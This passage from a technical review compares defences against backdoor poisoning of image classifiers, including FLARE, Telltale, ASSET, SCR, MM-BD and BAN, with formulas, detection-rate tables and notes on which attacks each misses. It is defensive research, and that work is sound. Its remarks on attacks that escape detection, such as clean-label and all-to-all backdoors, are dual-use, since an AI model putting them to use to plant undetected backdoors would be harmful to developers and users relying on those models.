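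Some attacks avoid this by keeping the trigger out of the training set, as the untargeted watermark with correct labels does. Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, hides its trigger in a similar way. The training images in these attacks share no patch to detect, and the separate changes to each image may not produce similar activations. FLARE's seven untargeted tests all put the trigger in the training images, so they don't cover this case.

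The trace could also have a benign source. If 1,000 photographs in a dataset came from one website and had the same logo in the corner, they might form the kind of compact cluster that FLARE flags. The same problem arises with Khaddaj and colleagues' hat and tennis ball.

FLARE's success, like the maps of hidden activations, is weak evidence about when a network learns the trigger, because marked images may stand out in the early layers of any network. Running FLARE's clustering on a clean network, and on the suspect network after each epoch, would show how much the backdoor contributes to this separation.

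The code for such a test is public in BackdoorBox, an open-source collection of backdoor attacks and defences that includes FLARE. BackdoorBox describes FLARE as effective against all three labelling rules, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Linshan Hou contributed to the toolbox and Yiming Li worked on both projects.

### Telltale and the rhythm of the loss

Telltale again uses the loss of individual images, but from a different part of training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, 2025) designed it for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. Such a company wants to clean a dataset once, before selling it, without knowing which models its customers will train. It may also have no images it knows are clean.

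Gao and colleagues found that the loss histories of poisoned and benign images overlap so much that they are almost impossible to separate directly, even after noise reduction. They also found that the relative difference is larger after the model has converged, so Telltale discards the early epochs, which anti-backdoor learning depends on.

It then converts what is left of each history into a spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation is fast and how much is slow. The standard tool for this is the Fourier transform. If ℓ(t) is an image's loss in epoch t and there are T epochs, the strength of frequency k is

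A(k) = |Σₜ ℓ(t) · exp(−2πikt/T)|

where i is the imaginary unit. Take eight epochs, and suppose that one image's loss alternates between 0 and 0.2 while another's is 0 for four epochs and then 0.2 for four. Both have an average loss of 0.1, so a detector that ranks images by average loss can't distinguish them. The spectrum can. All the fluctuation in the alternating history is at the highest frequency, k = 4, while the other history has none there and is strongest at k = 1.

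A spectrum of this kind also does not depend on when a pattern starts, provided that the pattern wraps around from the end of the recording to the beginning. Two poisoned images whose losses rise and fall in the same rhythm, but in different epochs, can therefore have very similar spectra, which may be why poisoned images are easier to group by their spectra than by their loss histories.

Telltale groups the spectra with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave unusual points outside every cluster. Most datasets have not been poisoned, so a method that always splits the data in two would throw away many good images. Telltale should find a single cluster in a clean dataset.

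Gao and colleagues report that Telltale detected at least 95.52% of poisoned samples in every evaluation, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. They tested it on images, audio and text, and on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The method isn't limited to images or classification because it uses the loss history, which is available for any model trained with a loss.

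Their attacks included "universal" backdoors, which work on images from any class, and "partial" ones, the source-specific attacks described earlier. Hou and colleagues object that Telltale was not tested on all-to-all or untargeted attacks. Gao and colleagues describe all-to-all backdoors as a variant of the two types they tested. That classification is reasonable, but all-to-all backdoors still need their own test, because the additive scoring model can represent a source-specific backdoor but not an all-to-all one.

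The success on partial backdoors suggests that the detector depends less on the trigger overriding everything else, because the network has to use both the trigger and the image's class in these attacks. But Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in loss histories to the model learning two distinct tasks, one for benign samples and one for poisoned samples. These tasks are less distinct in an all-to-all attack, because the network has to recognise a cat whether or not the image is marked. If a marked cat's loss rises whenever the network becomes less sure about cats in general, its history may look much like that of an unmarked cat.

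Untargeted attacks could be easier for Telltale to detect, because the loss on images whose labels the network has to memorise may stay high or fluctuate strongly after the benign losses have settled. Accidentally mislabelled images would behave similarly, though, so the detector might flag them too. Most developers would be glad to remove those, but flagging unusual genuine images is a more serious mistake.

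### Starting from images known to be clean

A defender who has some verified images can compare the suspect data with them. In principle, this works against any attack that assigns wrong labels, because the comparison uses only the mismatch between an image and its label. For example, a network that learned to recognise cats from verified images alone will have a high loss on a marked cat whether the attacker labelled it "deer", "airplane" or "ship".

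Verified images are scarce, and a network trained on few of them makes many mistakes. If it misclassifies 20% of benign images, flagging every image whose label disagrees with the network's prediction would remove 9,000 of the 45,000 benign images in the CIFAR-10 example. It would also miss clean-label attacks, because their labels are correct.

ASSET, a detector from 2023, uses the verified images together with the suspect ones. In its basic form, it trains a network to minimise

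(average loss on the verified images) − (average loss on the suspect dataset)

Suppose that 10% of the suspect dataset is poisoned, and that the network has the same average loss L_b on its benign images as on the verified ones. With L_p for the average loss on the poisoned images, the expression becomes

L_b − (0.9·L_b + 0.1·L_p) = 0.1·(L_b − L_p)

Most of the effect of the benign images cancels out, and training lowers the loss on them while raising it on the poisoned images. The defender can then look for images with a high loss. The calculation requires only that the network can distinguish the poisoned images from images like the verified ones, so the poisoned images need not share a label.

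*RPP* (2026) compares ASSET with other detectors on ten attacks. RPP is itself a certified detector, meaning that it comes with a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions, and it is designed for datasets in which some classes have many more images than others. The figures below are for classes of equal size. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate:

| Attack | ASSET | Confusion training | Anti-backdoor learning |
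|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.9% / 17.8% | 93.9% / 8.7% | 86.4% / 3.9% |
| Blend | 83.1% / 16.0% | 95.2% / 6.3% | 90.2% / 10.3% |
| Trojan | 90.4% / 18.3% | 88.9% / 5.0% | 85.0% / 4.8% |
| SIG | 86.7% / 20.0% | 92.0% / 19.6% | 85.1% / 8.3% |
| ISSBA | 91.2% / 8.8% | 95.2% / 11.0% | 52.8% / 3.5% |
| WaNet | 93.0% / 11.7% | 92.6% / 9.5% | 78.6% / 8.2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 52.9% / 15.4% | 82.1% / 11.2% | 20.3% / 1.7% |
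| Adaptive-Patch | 55.7% / 21.3% | 84.0% / 4.3% | 55.8% / 3.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 80.3% / 10.6% | 86.7% / 6.5% | 50.2% / 3.9% |
| Narcissus | 92.1% / 4.3% | 22.1% / 17.5% | 1.8% / 2.8% |

ASSET's advantage is clearest against Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger. Confusion training also uses clean images, so access to them can't fully explain this advantage. Narcissus optimises its trigger to resemble the features of the target class. Confusion training deliberately makes those features useless, so it may disable the trigger too. Gao and colleagues also report that confusion training fails against Narcissus.

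On most of the other attacks, ASSET was no better than confusion training and usually flagged more benign images. Gao and colleagues found its false positive rate unacceptable on clean datasets and report that it fails on partial backdoors. So a detector that doesn't rely on the trigger being easy to learn can still have trouble when the label depends on the image's class.

The comparison lists attacks by trigger and doesn't include separate all-to-all or untargeted versions of them. Three of the ten attacks (SIG, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus) can't be all-to-all in the usual sense, because they keep the correct labels.

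It also gives a reason to be careful with results from any one paper. Activation clustering found 91.7% of the Adaptive-Patch images and 88.0% of the Adaptive-Blend images here, but none in Qi and colleagues' main tests. Differences in network size and the number of poisoned images probably explain much of the gap.

Newer methods still use verified data. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a training set by measuring similarity to verified examples. *SCR* (2026) uses residuals, the differences between samples and a clean reference. Across four network types and three image datasets, SCR had detection rates of 98.9% to 99.9% and false positive rates of 0.2% to 2.0%.

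*SCR* also retrained a ResNet-18 on the cleaned data. Removing the images that SCR had flagged brought the average attack success rate below 1%. As a control, removing random images, with the same number taken from each class, left it at roughly 60% or more, so the smaller dataset does not explain the drop. Average benign accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the network's accuracy on the original, unpoisoned data.

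Removing exactly the poisoned images gave better accuracy on the target class than removing the images SCR selected, so SCR seems to mistakenly remove some useful examples of that class. The retraining results include accuracy for one target class, which suggests that they come from all-to-one attacks. The near-perfect figures are therefore better compared with the earlier detectors' all-to-one results than with FLARE's results on the two harder rules.

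### Inspecting the network for a backdoor

MM-BD and BAN test whether a finished network has a backdoor, without looking for the poisoned samples. MM-BD needs no clean images. For each class c, it searches for the input that maximises

(score of class c) − (highest score of any other class)

and checks whether one class can reach an unusually large value. In the scoring model for the all-to-one attack, an airplane with the white square scores 5 + 10 = 15 for "airplane" and 0 for everything else, a margin of 15. No other class can get a margin above 5, so "airplane" stands out.

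This detector relies on an assumption about the finished network's scores instead of one about learning speed, but it still compares the classes with each other. Like Neural Cleanse, it may therefore find no outlier in an all-to-all attack, even if the backdoor raises every class's margin.

BAN changes the network's weights in the direction that increases its loss. This tends to activate the backdoor in a backdoored network, which therefore responds differently from a clean one. BAN was a response to detectors that need the backdoor's features to be clearly distinguishable from benign features, a weakness similar to the one Hou and colleagues identify in dataset cleaning. With several target labels, though, the errors from the altered weights could spread over many classes, which would make them harder to recognise as the effect of a backdoor.

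Gao and colleagues point out that data sellers would have to repeat these tests on each customer's model after training. Even after a positive result, the seller still wouldn't know which images to remove.
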